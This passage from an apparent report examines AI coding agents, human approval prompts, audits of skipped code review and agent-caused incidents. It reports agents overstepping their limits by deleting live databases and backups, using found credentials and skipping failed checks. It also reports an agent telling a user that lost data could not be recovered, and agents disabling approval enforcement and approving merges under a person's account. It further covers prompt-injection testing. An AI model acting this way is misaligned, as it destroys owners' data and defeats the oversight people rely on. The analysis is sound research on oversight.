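The comparison also leaves out how many sessions the system flagged in each mode. Suppose it flagged 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 100,000 auto sessions. At Anthropic's rates, about six of the flagged manual sessions and seven of the flagged auto sessions would have contained serious harm. Serious harm would then be slightly more common in auto mode, even though a much smaller share of its flagged sessions contained it.

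### Faster work and the rival product

Anthropic presents auto mode as both safer and more productive. At Team and Enterprise customers that adopted it, auto mode users produce about 25% more pull requests. If both claims are right, human approval of each action was slowing work and adding little protection, and a firm would have reason to drop it even without competitors.

The 25% may partly reflect who adopted auto mode. In the study of the company that told its engineers to double their output, early adopters of AI tools were already far more productive than their colleagues. If the same is true of auto mode, its users would produce more pull requests even if it had no effect. To estimate the effect, Anthropic could follow the same people before and after they switch, or turn auto mode on for randomly chosen teams first.

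Extra pull requests also create work for reviewers. Two of the customers in Anthropic's announcement, Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro, use auto mode so that agents can work alone and people can review finished pull requests instead of individual actions. Reviewers may have less time for each change, and they won't see harm that leaves no trace in the code.

OpenAI's version, called Auto-review, appeared in April 2026, about a month after Anthropic described auto mode. Trębacz and colleagues report that sessions using it stop for human approval about 200 times less often than those in manual mode. Auto-review caught 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overreached. They argue that frequent prompts harm security because they lead users to turn off the checks, and also mention "large productivity costs". They warn that testers had misled Auto-review and that it should not be treated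 as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

Anthropic published a comparison of the two products when it announced the new default. It had commissioned Trajectory Labs to test them against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

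Most of this difference seems to come from the underlying models. Without permission checks, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against the Claude models and 19.03% against OpenAI's. Auto-review therefore prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while auto mode had almost none to prevent. The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, and the test did not use either company's own browser tools. According to a footnote, OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before, which could change the results.

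The two companies clearly compete over these features, but the effect on safety is ambiguous. Competition gives each company a reason to remove interruptions and also a reason to show customers that its automated check is safe. Both had a reason to act even without a rival, because so many users were bypassing the prompts.

### Whether human approval is worth keeping

*The End of Code Review* argues that human code review has become redundant and that requiring it when agents write the code is a dead end. It argues that people approve code that looks right and passes its tests because careful review takes too much effort. It proposes that an independent agent review the work and call on people when the agents are uncertain, or when a change is risky, introduces a new design or is regulated.

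Anthropic's experiment supports this argument as it applies to routine approval prompts. It gives weaker support for ending code review, because a reviewer sees a whole change and can take time to study it, whereas a user sees one command in the middle of other work. The paper itself reports no new experiment. Automated reviewers also have weaknesses, some of them deliberate. OpenAI accepted that its code-review agent would find somewhat fewer real problems in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers tend to bypass a tool that raises too many.

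The opposing view is that human approval fails because nobody designed it for human attention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who mainly approve an agent's work get less practice doing it and become worse at judging it. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and later agents become harder to check.

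Their remedies would change both the software and the reviewer's job. An agent could present related actions for approval in one batch. Reviewers could record their own view of an important decision before seeing the agent's recommendation. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, remove output targets that discourage scrutiny, and ensure that reviewers do not benefit from approving the work.

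Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in agents' output, which would let companies routinely run the kind of test Anthropic ran as an experiment. If the online shop planted 50 harmless fakes in a month and its engineers caught seven, it would know that its human check was about as weak as that of Anthropic's testers. It could then change the prompts, give the reviewers a rest or rely on an automated check. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results to rate employees.

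Passi and Singh, writing for Data & Society, say effective oversight requires that people understand what the agent can and cannot do, see what it is doing, have real control over it and be able to intervene in time. They want the companies that build agents to make their agents' work easier to inspect, and the organisations that use them to give reviewers time, training and authority. Otherwise, reviewers take the blame for failures they had no real chance of preventing.

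This side has better evidence for the problem than for its solutions. Passi and Singh base their primer on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, while Mitchell and colleagues draw mainly on research into earlier forms of automation and do not test their proposals on agents. Passi co-wrote both works, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Hossain and colleagues' experiment gives some support for better prompts, but it lasted only about 20 minutes per person, so it cannot show whether the benefit lasts over months of use.

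The two sides are closer on routine commands than their titles suggest. Mitchell and colleagues also favour automated checks and letting agents act without asking within set limits, while *The End of Code Review* leaves high-risk decisions to people. Anthropic also still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The two sides still disagree about whether people can stay skilled and alert enough for the few decisions left to them.

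Human approval would be most valuable if it caught the dangerous commands that the classifier misses. Anthropic's testers caught 5% of those. If a better-designed check caught 60%, the combined catch rate of the classifier and human approval would rise from 89% to about 96%, and dangerous commands would get through less than half as often. Researchers could test a redesigned prompt against an ordinary one in long sessions where people see only the uncertain cases and real danger is rare.

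Even if the redesigned prompt worked, vendors might be reluctant to adopt it. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. A vendor that adds pauses for thought could lose customers to one that removes them, unless buyers can see the benefit or all vendors have to add them.

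## How often security review is skipped: surveys and repository audits

The experiments on approval prompts measured what people miss when software prompts them to check something. Surveys and repository audits measure how often a proper check happens, but "skipped" can mean four different things in them. Suppose an agent's change makes an online shop write card numbers to a log file. The change may have had no review, a colleague may have checked only whether payments still worked, the only reviewer may have been a machine, or somebody may have noticed the card numbers and the shop released the change anyway. More reviewers would help in the first case but not in the last, because the shop already knew about the problem.

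### Changes that nobody reviewed

The highest figures come from CodePulse (2026), which sells software for tracking development teams. It analysed 802,979 merged pull requests from public GitHub data and counted a change as unreviewed if it had no approval, no request for changes and no review comment. In 2025, 90% of changes over 1,000 lines were unreviewed, up from 83% in 2024. Across changes of all sizes, about 85% were unreviewed.

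The GitHub data are weak evidence about firms. They contain more repositories (262,212) than developers (191,099), so many of the projects probably have one author and nobody else to review the work. Ash acknowledges in *What I learned analyzing 800K GitHub pull requests* that the data include solo projects. CodePulse also assumes that no other developer approved the 71% of changes that authors merged themselves, but in many teams the author merges a change after a colleague has approved it.

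Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 44.3% of 230 agent-written pull requests merged between 7 May and 5 June 2026 had no human reviewer other than the author. It counts only repositories that an organisation owns or that have at least ten stars (GitHub's form of bookmarking), which excludes most personal projects. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 51%. The unreviewed share ranged from 12.5% for Cursor to 66.7% for Claude Code, but the figures for individual agents are based on even fewer pull requests. The sample also includes no human-written pull requests for comparison.

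Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) do make that comparison in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*. They examined repositories with at least 100 stars to which both agents and people had submitted changes. The table converts their counts into shares of all pull requests.

| Who reviewed the change | Written by an agent (9,616) | Written by a person (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 29% | 35% |
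| Only AI reviewers | 41% | 35% |
| At least one person | 30% | 31% |

A person took part in reviewing about 30% of the changes, and the share was almost the same for agent-written and human-written changes. The roughly 70% of agents' changes without human review therefore does not by itself show that agents were the cause. But about 26% of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, compared with 2% on human-written changes. The counts include submitted changes that were never merged, so they do not show how much unreviewed code reached users.

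Other audits give much lower baselines. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, a steady 14% or so of merged human-written changes had no human review. In the open-source AI projects that *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* studied, the share was about 20%, as it had been before agents. The review rate for AI-written changes in those projects was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the calculation is weighted by contributor, so a few prolific users of AI probably account for it. The choice of sample therefore matters more than whether an agent wrote the code. In the *3100 Opinions* data, agents' changes can also have more or less independent review than people's, depending on whether the developer who instructed the agent counts as a reviewer.

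Companies also skipped review before agents arrived. Graphite's *State of code review 2024* (2024) covers about five million pull requests from July 2023 to June 2024. Companies with up to 20 engineers were 4.5 times as likely to skip review as those with 50 or more, and merged a typical change in about 4 hours, compared with 13 at the larger companies. Small companies may skip review because competition threatens their survival or because only one person knows the code, and Graphite's figures fit both explanations. Like Faros, Graphite gives no overall rate of skipped review.

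Orca Security's *2026 State of AppSec Report* (2026) examined the settings of more than 1,000 organisations that use its security platform. It found that 26% required no code review and 25% had no branch protection, the GitHub feature that can block unapproved changes. A firm may be included in these figures even if only one of its repositories has the problem. The settings also show only what firms permit, since engineers may review every change without being required to, or approve every change unread to satisfy a rule.

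Surveys of practice are more reassuring. In the LeadDev AI Code Review Report 2026, a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, 82% said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, sponsored the survey. In a separate LeadDev report, 57% of organisations require human review of all such code. But only 48% of developers in a survey by Sonar, which also sells code-checking tools, always verify AI-written code before committing it. These answers can all be true, because "most or all" is a lower standard than "always", and a developer who commits unchecked code may expect a colleague to review it later.

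### Reviews that did not look for weaknesses

A change can pass code review without anyone asking how an attacker might use it. The best baseline for security review itself is CrowdStrike's *2024 State of Application Security Report*, which surveyed 400 US security professionals in July 2023, before coding agents were common. On average, respondents estimated that 54% of major code changes had a full security review before release. The other 46% may have had an ordinary code review, a partial security review or no review. Only 13% of respondents said that every major change had a full security review.

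The same survey shows why full security review is hard to sustain as output rises. A review took more than one working day at 81% of organisations. The median was ten participants per review and four reviews a week. CrowdStrike estimates that each participant spends about one working day a week on reviews. If agents tripled the number of major changes and the organisation reviewed the same share, each participant would spend about three days a week. A firm could cut back on review for this reason even if it had no competitors. CrowdStrike sells an alternative to manual review, so it benefits from making manual review look burdensome.

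Starting security review late can also weaken it. Help Net Security's *Inside the application security crisis no one wants to talk about* describes a 2025 survey of 250 senior IT and security leaders in North America by Cypress Data Defense, a security firm. In 57% of cases, organisations did not involve security staff until just before deployment. By then, fixing a flawed design would delay a product that others consider finished.

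Newer surveys measure understanding more than security. In the LeadDev survey, 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 58% said they understand the intent of AI-generated changes but not every detail. Sixty-eight percent said reviewers do not consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny, and only 14% said their organisation has clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports on a survey by the debugging company Undo, in which 300 engineering leaders said that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before their teams fully understand it. An engineer who does not understand how a login function works is unlikely to find a way to bypass it, but neither survey's published results show how often reviewers looked for such flaws.

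Repository audits cannot fill this gap well. Duma and colleagues count both detailed criticism and comments such as "lgtm" (looks good to me) as human review. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) examines whether security-related changes by agents receive closer scrutiny, but it uses merge outcomes and review delays as proxies, and neither measures attention.

### Changes that only a machine checked

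The most quoted LeadDev result is that 47% of respondents say their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote. Many of these organisations probably have people review the code too, since 82% of respondents reported manual review of most or all AI-written code. If both percentages have the same base, at least 29% of respondents gave both answers.

In the same survey, 74% said that a human always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. This protects against false alarms but not against weaknesses the tool misses, because nobody is shown them. An agent that reviews its own work may also repeat the mistake that caused a weakness, which is the problem of shared errors that Catalini and colleagues raised.

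CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's own low-risk changes ship without human review. The company records the defects each engineer introduces, and engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review lose the freedom to skip it until their record improves. Gill would have changes to payments, access rules and databases reviewed by an engineer who owns that area. This resembles Meta's system and has the same weakness, which is that someone or something must first recognise that a change is risky. The LeadDev respondents doubted that reviewers can do this reliably.

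### Known weaknesses that firms released anyway

Surveys by security vendors find that most organisations knowingly release vulnerable code. The largest, announced in Checkmarx's *95% of CISOs Pressured to Suppress or Delay Compliance-Related Security Issues* (2026), covered 2,350 heads of security, security managers and developers in 14 countries in March 2026. Checkmarx sells tools for finding and fixing vulnerable code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three-Quarters of Firms Knowingly Ship Vulnerable Code* (2026) reports the survey's main finding, that 75% "often or sometimes" deploy code they know is vulnerable.

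This percentage is a share of organisations, not of changes. Suppose 100 firms each release 1,000 changes a year, and 75 of them knowingly release one with a weakness. The survey figure would be 75%, but only 0.075% of the changes would be affected. "Vulnerable" can also mean anything from an exposed customer database to a theoretical flaw in an internal tool, and it may be sensible to release a tool with that kind of flaw.

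Infosecurity Magazine's *75% of Firms Deploy Vulnerable Code Amid Pressure on CISOs, Report Finds* lists the reasons respondents gave. The percentages given for them add up to more than 100, so respondents could evidently choose more than one.

| Reason for deploying the code | Share |
|---|---|
| Other controls were thought to reduce the risk enough | 30% |
| They hoped nobody would discover the weakness | 30% |
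| A business, feature or security deadline | 27% |
| The weakness was too difficult or slow to fix | 27% |
| Nobody detected it until after deployment | 27% |

Respondents cited deadlines no more often than difficulty or misplaced hope. The deadline answer also includes security deadlines, as when a firm releases an urgent fix that has a smaller flaw. The last answer does not describe a knowing release, which suggests that some respondents read the question loosely. Competition is not on the published list, but a manager who cites a deadline may have set it because of a rival. The survey has no question about where deadlines come from.

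Survey wording can change how important deadlines appear. In the Cypress survey, 62% of organisations knowingly deploy vulnerable code to meet delivery deadlines, more than twice Checkmarx's 27%. As reported, the Cypress result combines deploying vulnerable code and the reason for it in one statement, so a respondent who had done so for another reason might still agree. The samples also differ, since Cypress surveyed only senior leaders in North America.

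Pressure from within the firm is better documented than pressure from rivals. In the Checkmarx survey, 95% of heads of security reported pressure to hold back or postpone security problems that affect compliance when these threaten a business deadline, and 47% feel it frequently, according to Checkmarx's *Just Launched*. This fits the account of output targets, though "pressure" could range from a colleague's impatience to an executive's order.

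The share of organisations that knowingly release vulnerable code was 67% in 2024, according to Checkmarx's *Developers knowingly push vulnerable code, despite growing breach risk*. It rose to 81% in 2025 and fell to 75% in 2026, while agents were becoming much more common, so the trend does not simply follow the spread of agents. The sample also grew from about 1,500 people to 2,350, and answers vary with the respondent's role. For example, 11% of heads of security said their organisation had avoided breaches in the past year, compared with 1% of security managers.

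Within the 2026 survey, however, firms with more AI-written code release known weaknesses more often. The rate rises from 14% at firms where AI writes up to a fifth of production code to 47% where it writes more than four-fifths. Every group is below the overall rate of 75%, so this comparison must use a stricter measure, perhaps counting only respondents who answered "often". Checkmarx says more AI code means more risk, but firms that let AI write nearly everything may have been less cautious to begin with, and the survey did not follow them over time.

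### Vulnerability rates in agent-written code

The published rates depend heavily on what researchers tested. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites work by Wessling in which 45% of code samples from AI models failed security tests, and newer and larger models did no better. Schreiber and Tippe's *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) scanned 7,703 public files that developers had credited to AI tools and found no identifiable weakness in 87.9% of them. More than 90% of those files came from ChatGPT, so the result mostly measures chatbot output rather than agent output.

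In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi and Turzo (2026) picked out 675 security-related changes from more than 33,000 made by AI agents and found that a small set of weaknesses kept recurring. These included injection flaws, in which an attacker's input runs as a command, and path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. Such weaknesses may be rarer in the other 98% of changes, because code that deals with security has more opportunities for them.

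A high rate of flaws in agents' code shows that agents are worse than people only if people's rate is lower. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found passwords or keys written directly into the code in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of people's. Claude Code's rate was higher than people's, at 3.3%, while Codex and Cursor were at 0.5% each. But CodeRabbit compared 470 open-source pull requests and found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in people's. That count covers logic, maintainability and performance as well as security, and the company sells a product for finding such issues.

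None of these rates is broken down by whether a person had reviewed the code, so they don't measure the effect of skipping review. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, come closest to linking review with defects. They studied the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects and concluded that AI-introduced defects persist longer and spread further where review is shallow. This is a correlation, and neglected projects may have both shallow review and slow repairs. Wang and colleagues also had to infer which code AI had written. Their method attributes 60–68% of contributions to AI throughout 2022, mostly before ChatGPT existed, so it probably mislabelled a lot of human work.

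He and colleagues reported no extra bug fixes after AI-written changes, but those changes were as likely as others to receive human review, so this finding does not show the effect of skipping review either. A more direct test would be to compare the weaknesses in code merged before and after projects start or stop requiring review.

### The causes practitioners name

Engineers most often say that reviewers skim because agents produce code faster than a team can add reviewers, which leaves each reviewer with more to read. They also say that long hours of reviewing wear down the motivation to do it well. These explanations come from *3100 Opinions*, for which Agarwal, Miller, Kästner and Vasilescu collected 38,709 blog articles and Reddit threads, used AI models to label a random sample of 3,100, and built a causal model from the results by hand.

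Two features of AI-written code would also reduce scrutiny, even at a firm with no deadline and plenty of reviewers. The code looks polished, and reviewers tend to relax when code looks professional, although subtle faults are harder to find in it. It also has no human author who can explain why it works as it does, so a careful reviewer has to work out its purpose first.

Practitioners also say that skimming makes later reviews worse, because people who stop reading changes closely lose their understanding of the codebase. To avoid this, some treat agents' work with suspicion and read every line, which catches more problems but takes longer. Practitioners favour requiring human approval only for consequential changes, because requiring it for every change adds delay.

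The paper does not list competition between firms among its causes. This omission is weak evidence against competition playing a role, because the paper's model starts from properties of agent-written code, such as its volume and polish. An engineer on Reddit can see a queue of 30 pull requests but may not know why executives wanted them. The paper presents its model as a set of claims to test, and warns that its sources include vendor advocacy and possibly AI-written text.

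### What approvals conceal inside a private firm

Public repositories are a poor guide to private ones. Open-source projects review strangers' contributions and rarely have paying customers or contracts, while a bank may require approvals that hobbyists would not accept. Agents that work through a developer's own account may leave no public trace, as Amplifying notes, so audits miss some of their work. Surveys reach private firms, but they often ask for facts that employers do not collect. In the LeadDev survey, 24% said their organisation tracks no measure of code review, and only 22% said it tracks defects that reach production.

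Even complete private records can mislead. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examined 786 merged pull requests at Bashi AI, a London start-up where Manji leads a three-person engineering team. In the first ten weeks, 264 of 391 merges, excluding routine ones by bots, had no prior approval from anyone but the author. From 3 October 2026, the firm enforced a rule requiring approval from someone else. All 263 merges into its main code after that, again excluding routine ones by bots, complied, so an audit of the kind described above would record a complete success.

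For 71 of those merges, or 27%, the only approval came from an agent using Manji's account. Manji had made some of these decisions himself and left others to the agent, but nobody recorded which, and GitHub displayed them all as ordinary approvals by the technical lead. The reviews of the other 192 may not be purely human either, since one of the two engineers said that agents read the changes and draft the reviews, while the engineer checks their findings and decides.

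The firm's agents could also change the rule. During an emergency security repair at the end of September, they switched enforcement off before individual merges and back on afterwards. Before the rule took full effect, seventeen merges into protected code went through without the required evidence, and four of them were never approved.

The need to win customers led Bashi AI to tighten its rule. Prospective clients wanted to know how it protected their confidential documents, and it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of a company's controls. But the clients and the auditor would see only the approvals. By mid-October, 43 of the 71 changes that an agent had approved were in the live product, and Manji expects an auditor to assume that the lead gave each approval.

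## Incidents at firms using agents and the checks added afterwards

Bashi AI tightened its approval rule to win clients. Other firms have added checks after an agent, or somebody relying on one, broke something. Amazon is the best-known example, though it disputes much of the reporting.

### Amazon's two episodes

In December 2025, a service run by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, failed for 13 hours. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* summarises a Financial Times report in which several anonymous employees blamed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. While working autonomously, Kiro ran into a problem and chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon had a rule that should have prevented this. According to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change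 before pushing it, but it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected.

Amazon attributes the interruption to user error, a misconfigured role, and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It describes the event as extremely limited. The only service that failed was Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, and it failed in only one of 39 regions. No customer contacted Amazon about it. The company nevertheless added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access.

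The two accounts differ more about blame than about events. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but most engineers would probably have hesitated before deleting a live one. Peer review of production access is a sensible remedy whichever account is correct.

In the second, much more visible episode, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). In the worst, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure, devoted the weekly operations meeting on 10 March to the failures. A document prepared for the meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern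 of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. The Financial Times saw two versions of the document and reported that the reference was gone before the meeting began.

Treadwell also wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established, and he promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. The Financial Times story, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, adds that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change, which was the detail that drew the most attention.

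Amazon calls reports of new approval requirements false. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In its account, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems then let the mistake spread further than they should have. This is partly compatible with the deleted reference, because a change that a person writes on an AI tool's advice is arguably "AI-assisted". But Amazon's denial directly contradicts the newspaper's report of a sign-off rule. Treadwell may have proposed a rule that Amazon never adopted, or the newspaper may have misread the note. *Governing AI Agents*, a Wharton commentary, presents the extra senior reviews as fact, which is more than the evidence supports.

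It is not publicly known whether the added checks lasted. Business Insider reported in March that Treadwell's plan was temporary from the start, with two people reviewing each change to about 335 critical systems for 90 days. That period would have ended in June. The same month, a senior Amazon security engineer argued that human approval breaks down under repetition, according to a local news site's article, *Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails* (Hembree, 2026).

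An October memo to Amazon's software engineers, published in Terkowitz's *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (2026), calls counts of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" and warns that using them as targets could cause harm. But it also says these measures correlate well with the results that matter, and it urges engineers to bring AI into their daily work as soon as possible. Amazon's leaders evidently know the risk of output targets, but that doesn't show whether a second person still reads changes to the checkout page.

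Amazon was cutting about 30,000 corporate jobs and spending heavily on AI at the time, which suggests strong pressure for efficiency. But none of the published documents links a missing check to a rival, so the case does not show that competition had weakened the checks.

### Agents with too much access

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him, wrongly, that the data could not be recovered. The freeze was only an instruction, and no software enforced it. In response, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and live databases and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

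In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, identifies the company as the start-up PocketOS and writes that the agent found an access key in the code it was scanning, used it to reach the database, and deleted the backups too. Smith's account of how the agent got access remains unconfirmed. In July, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test copy, and backups restored only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame").

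Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a Swedish television series' production server and reportedly deleted the finished season. The backup had failed, so the editors had to recut everything from the raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor" rather than AI. Like Amazon's explanation, this is probably true but incomplete, because somebody gave the agent permission to delete the files and the agent then deleted them.

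Code review would not have prevented any of these losses, because the agents acted directly on live systems. Each firm needed to narrow the agent's access, add an approval prompt for deletions, or keep a backup that the agent could not reach. The press reports come mostly from the people who lost data, and they may not know or may not want to admit how much access they had granted.

In a March 2026 article, Anthropic published a few entries from an internal log of its agents' mistakes. They include the uploaded access token and the attempted database changes described earlier. In another entry, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared server. The article also gives other examples from internal use. One agent hit an access error and began searching for other credentials. Another, after its release failed a preliminary check, tried again with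 an option that skips the check. Anthropic attributes the logged mistakes to overeagerness, meaning that the agent took steps its user had not intended while trying to finish the task.

Because Anthropic chose which entries to publish and gave no totals, outsiders can't calculate how often such mistakes happen. A log like this is still more useful to a firm than a list of disasters, because it includes attempts that caused no loss. If an agent looks for spare credentials and finds none, the firm can still learn which access to remove.

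### Why an outage alone proves little about agents

On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service failed for about a day, along with other Microsoft 365 services. Many people suspected AI, but the next day Microsoft called the outage "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI / agents", in a statement quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*.

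Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the failure to a hidden Windows defect in its email service's gateway servers. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft considers that combination normal, but with the defect present, the servers stopped responding. Traffic then moved to the remaining servers and overloaded them. More than 80% failed in under two hours, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), which summarises an earlier version of Microsoft's findings.

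The fix that introduced the defect in July ran without trouble for over three months. Microsoft had tested the fix on machines with fewer processor cores and different traffic, so the tests never triggered the defect. The company's usual tools for undoing a change didn't help because the change was so old.

On 13 November Microsoft blamed an earlier network capacity upgrade, and only later the Windows fix. Its denial about agents therefore came before it had finished investigating, and it had an interest in denying this because it sells agents. But its final account is detailed and describes a familiar type of failure, much like CrowdStrike's, in which a long record of success hid an untested condition.

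Seven organisations had major outages within five days that month, including the US aviation regulator, which grounded departures for over four hours. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, accepts Microsoft's denial. He argues that people designed, reviewed and tested the failed systems in the old way, so reviewing less carefully now will make matters worse. He may be right about the risk, but the outages show only that human review misses serious faults, which supporters of automated review could also cite.

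A single outage that follows an agent's change is weak evidence that agents are less safe than people. If agents help with 80% of a firm's changes and are exactly as safe as people, about eight of every ten outages caused by changes will follow agent-assisted ones. Agents look more dangerous only if their share of outages is clearly higher than their share of comparable changes. By Amazon's count, AI tools played a part in one of its four March incidents. They probably also played a part in more than a quarter of its changes, though that figure is unpublished. If so, they were under-represented among the incidents, but four incidents are far too few to show whether the tools are more or less safe than people.

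### Whether losses bring checks back

Firms tighten checks after a loss, sometimes without a regulator's order. Replit separated its databases. Amazon added peer review after an interruption that no customer had asked about, and says it did so to learn from experience. It described these safeguards publicly only after the Financial Times reported the event, so press attention may have contributed.

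Such corrections tend to be narrow. Amazon updated its guidance after the bad wiki advice. After a loss in 2011, Knight Capital addressed only the fault behind it, and in 2012 it had a much larger loss. A firm that treats a deleted database as a permissions problem will fix the permissions, but its reviewers may still approve changes without reading them.

Firms learn very little from rare failures. Suppose dropping a check raises the chance of a disaster from 1% to 3% a year. A firm that drops it still has a 74% chance of ten years without a disaster, compared with 90% if it keeps the check. Ten quiet years are therefore weak evidence that the check was unnecessary, but managers will naturally read them as proof. An industry with 1,000 such firms would have about 20 extra disasters a year. It could learn much faster, but only if the firms disclosed them, whereas the public knows about Kiro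 because employees talked to a newspaper.

Firms also learn less from an incident when the harm comes long after the faulty change. Microsoft's defect took more than three months to cause harm, and a security weakness can go unnoticed for years. By then the team has made thousands of other changes, the reviewer may have left, and the manager has already received credit for fast delivery. Investigators can still find the faulty change, but they have a harder time showing that a more careful review would have caught it.

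When an incident harms others, the firm may have no loss of its own to learn from. An online shop notices a crashed checkout within minutes because sales stop. But if the shop leaks card numbers, banks and customers bear much of the cost and may never discover which shop was responsible.

American laboratories that read cervical smears had all three problems in the 1980s. Missed abnormalities were uncommon, the cancer appeared years later, and the patient suffered the harm. In 1987, Walt Bogdanich of *The Wall Street Journal* reported that some laboratories paid technicians by the slide and that some read far too many. Congress passed a stricter laboratory law the following year. The resulting rules impose checks that losses had not been enough to make laboratories adopt themselves: a technician may read no more than 100 slides a day, and laboratories must recheck at least 10% of the slides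 judged normal.

Competition also affects whether a firm restores checks after a failure. The firm now has a better idea of the harm that missing checks can cause, but its rivals may not, and restoring the checks still slows it down relative to them. Losses should therefore be most effective at getting firms to restore checks when failures are frequent, show up quickly and hurt the firm itself. An agent deleting its owner's database fits that description better than an agent introducing a subtle security weakness.

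### Review targets and stricter checks for risky changes

Before it suffers any loss, a firm with an output target can also set a target for human review coverage, the share of changes that somebody other than the author reviews. At the company that told its engineers to double their output, people reviewed about 68% of pull requests in April 2026. Keeping coverage at its earlier level of 89% would have required about 31% more reviews. Managers could have seen that extra work in advance and decided whether to take it on with existing staff, hire reviewers or slow down.

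The evidence for coverage targets is indirect, and they are easy to game. Bashi AI nominally achieved full coverage, but an agent gave 27% of the approvals. Silent approvals also count as coverage, so a reviewer under pressure can meet the target by approving faster. A coverage target needs a separate measure of whether the reviews find problems.

Reviewing every change may not be worth the time. Suppose an online shop makes 1,000 changes a month, a proper review of each takes two hours, and the 100 changes that affect payments, passwords or customer data contain 70% of the serious faults. Reviewing everything would take 2,000 hours a month, while reviewing only those 100 would take 200 hours and still cover the changes containing 70% of the serious faults. If the shop's sorting system wrongly labels a fifth of the risky changes as safe, that share could fall to 56%, so the shop would have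 to check the sorting by reviewing a random sample of the changes labelled safe.

Few of the changes that Meta's system approved without a person were later reverted. This is the best evidence that sorting can work, though the revert rate doesn't measure how many of those changes a careful reviewer would have stopped. Wharton recommends senior review of AI-assisted or AI-suggested changes that affect revenue, compliance or customers. Such a rule depends on engineers reporting where an idea came from. In the Amazon incident, a person made the mistake after reading an AI tool's advice and might not have considered the change AI-assisted. It is safer to base the rule on what a change could damage, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote it.

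The same principle applies to actions. A firm can let an agent read logs freely but require a second person's approval, or a 24-hour delay, before anything deletes live data or its backups. This would slow little work, because such deletions are rare, and it would have given PocketOS more than nine seconds to stop the deletion of its data.

### Reviewer rotation

Rotating reviewers addresses fatigue by giving each of them regular breaks. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied such breaks in the 1940s, when the British air force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines. His volunteers watched a clock-like pointer for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour, but not when they alternated half-hour watches with half-hour rests. European aviation rules have long applied this idea to airport screeners, who normally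 look at X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time.

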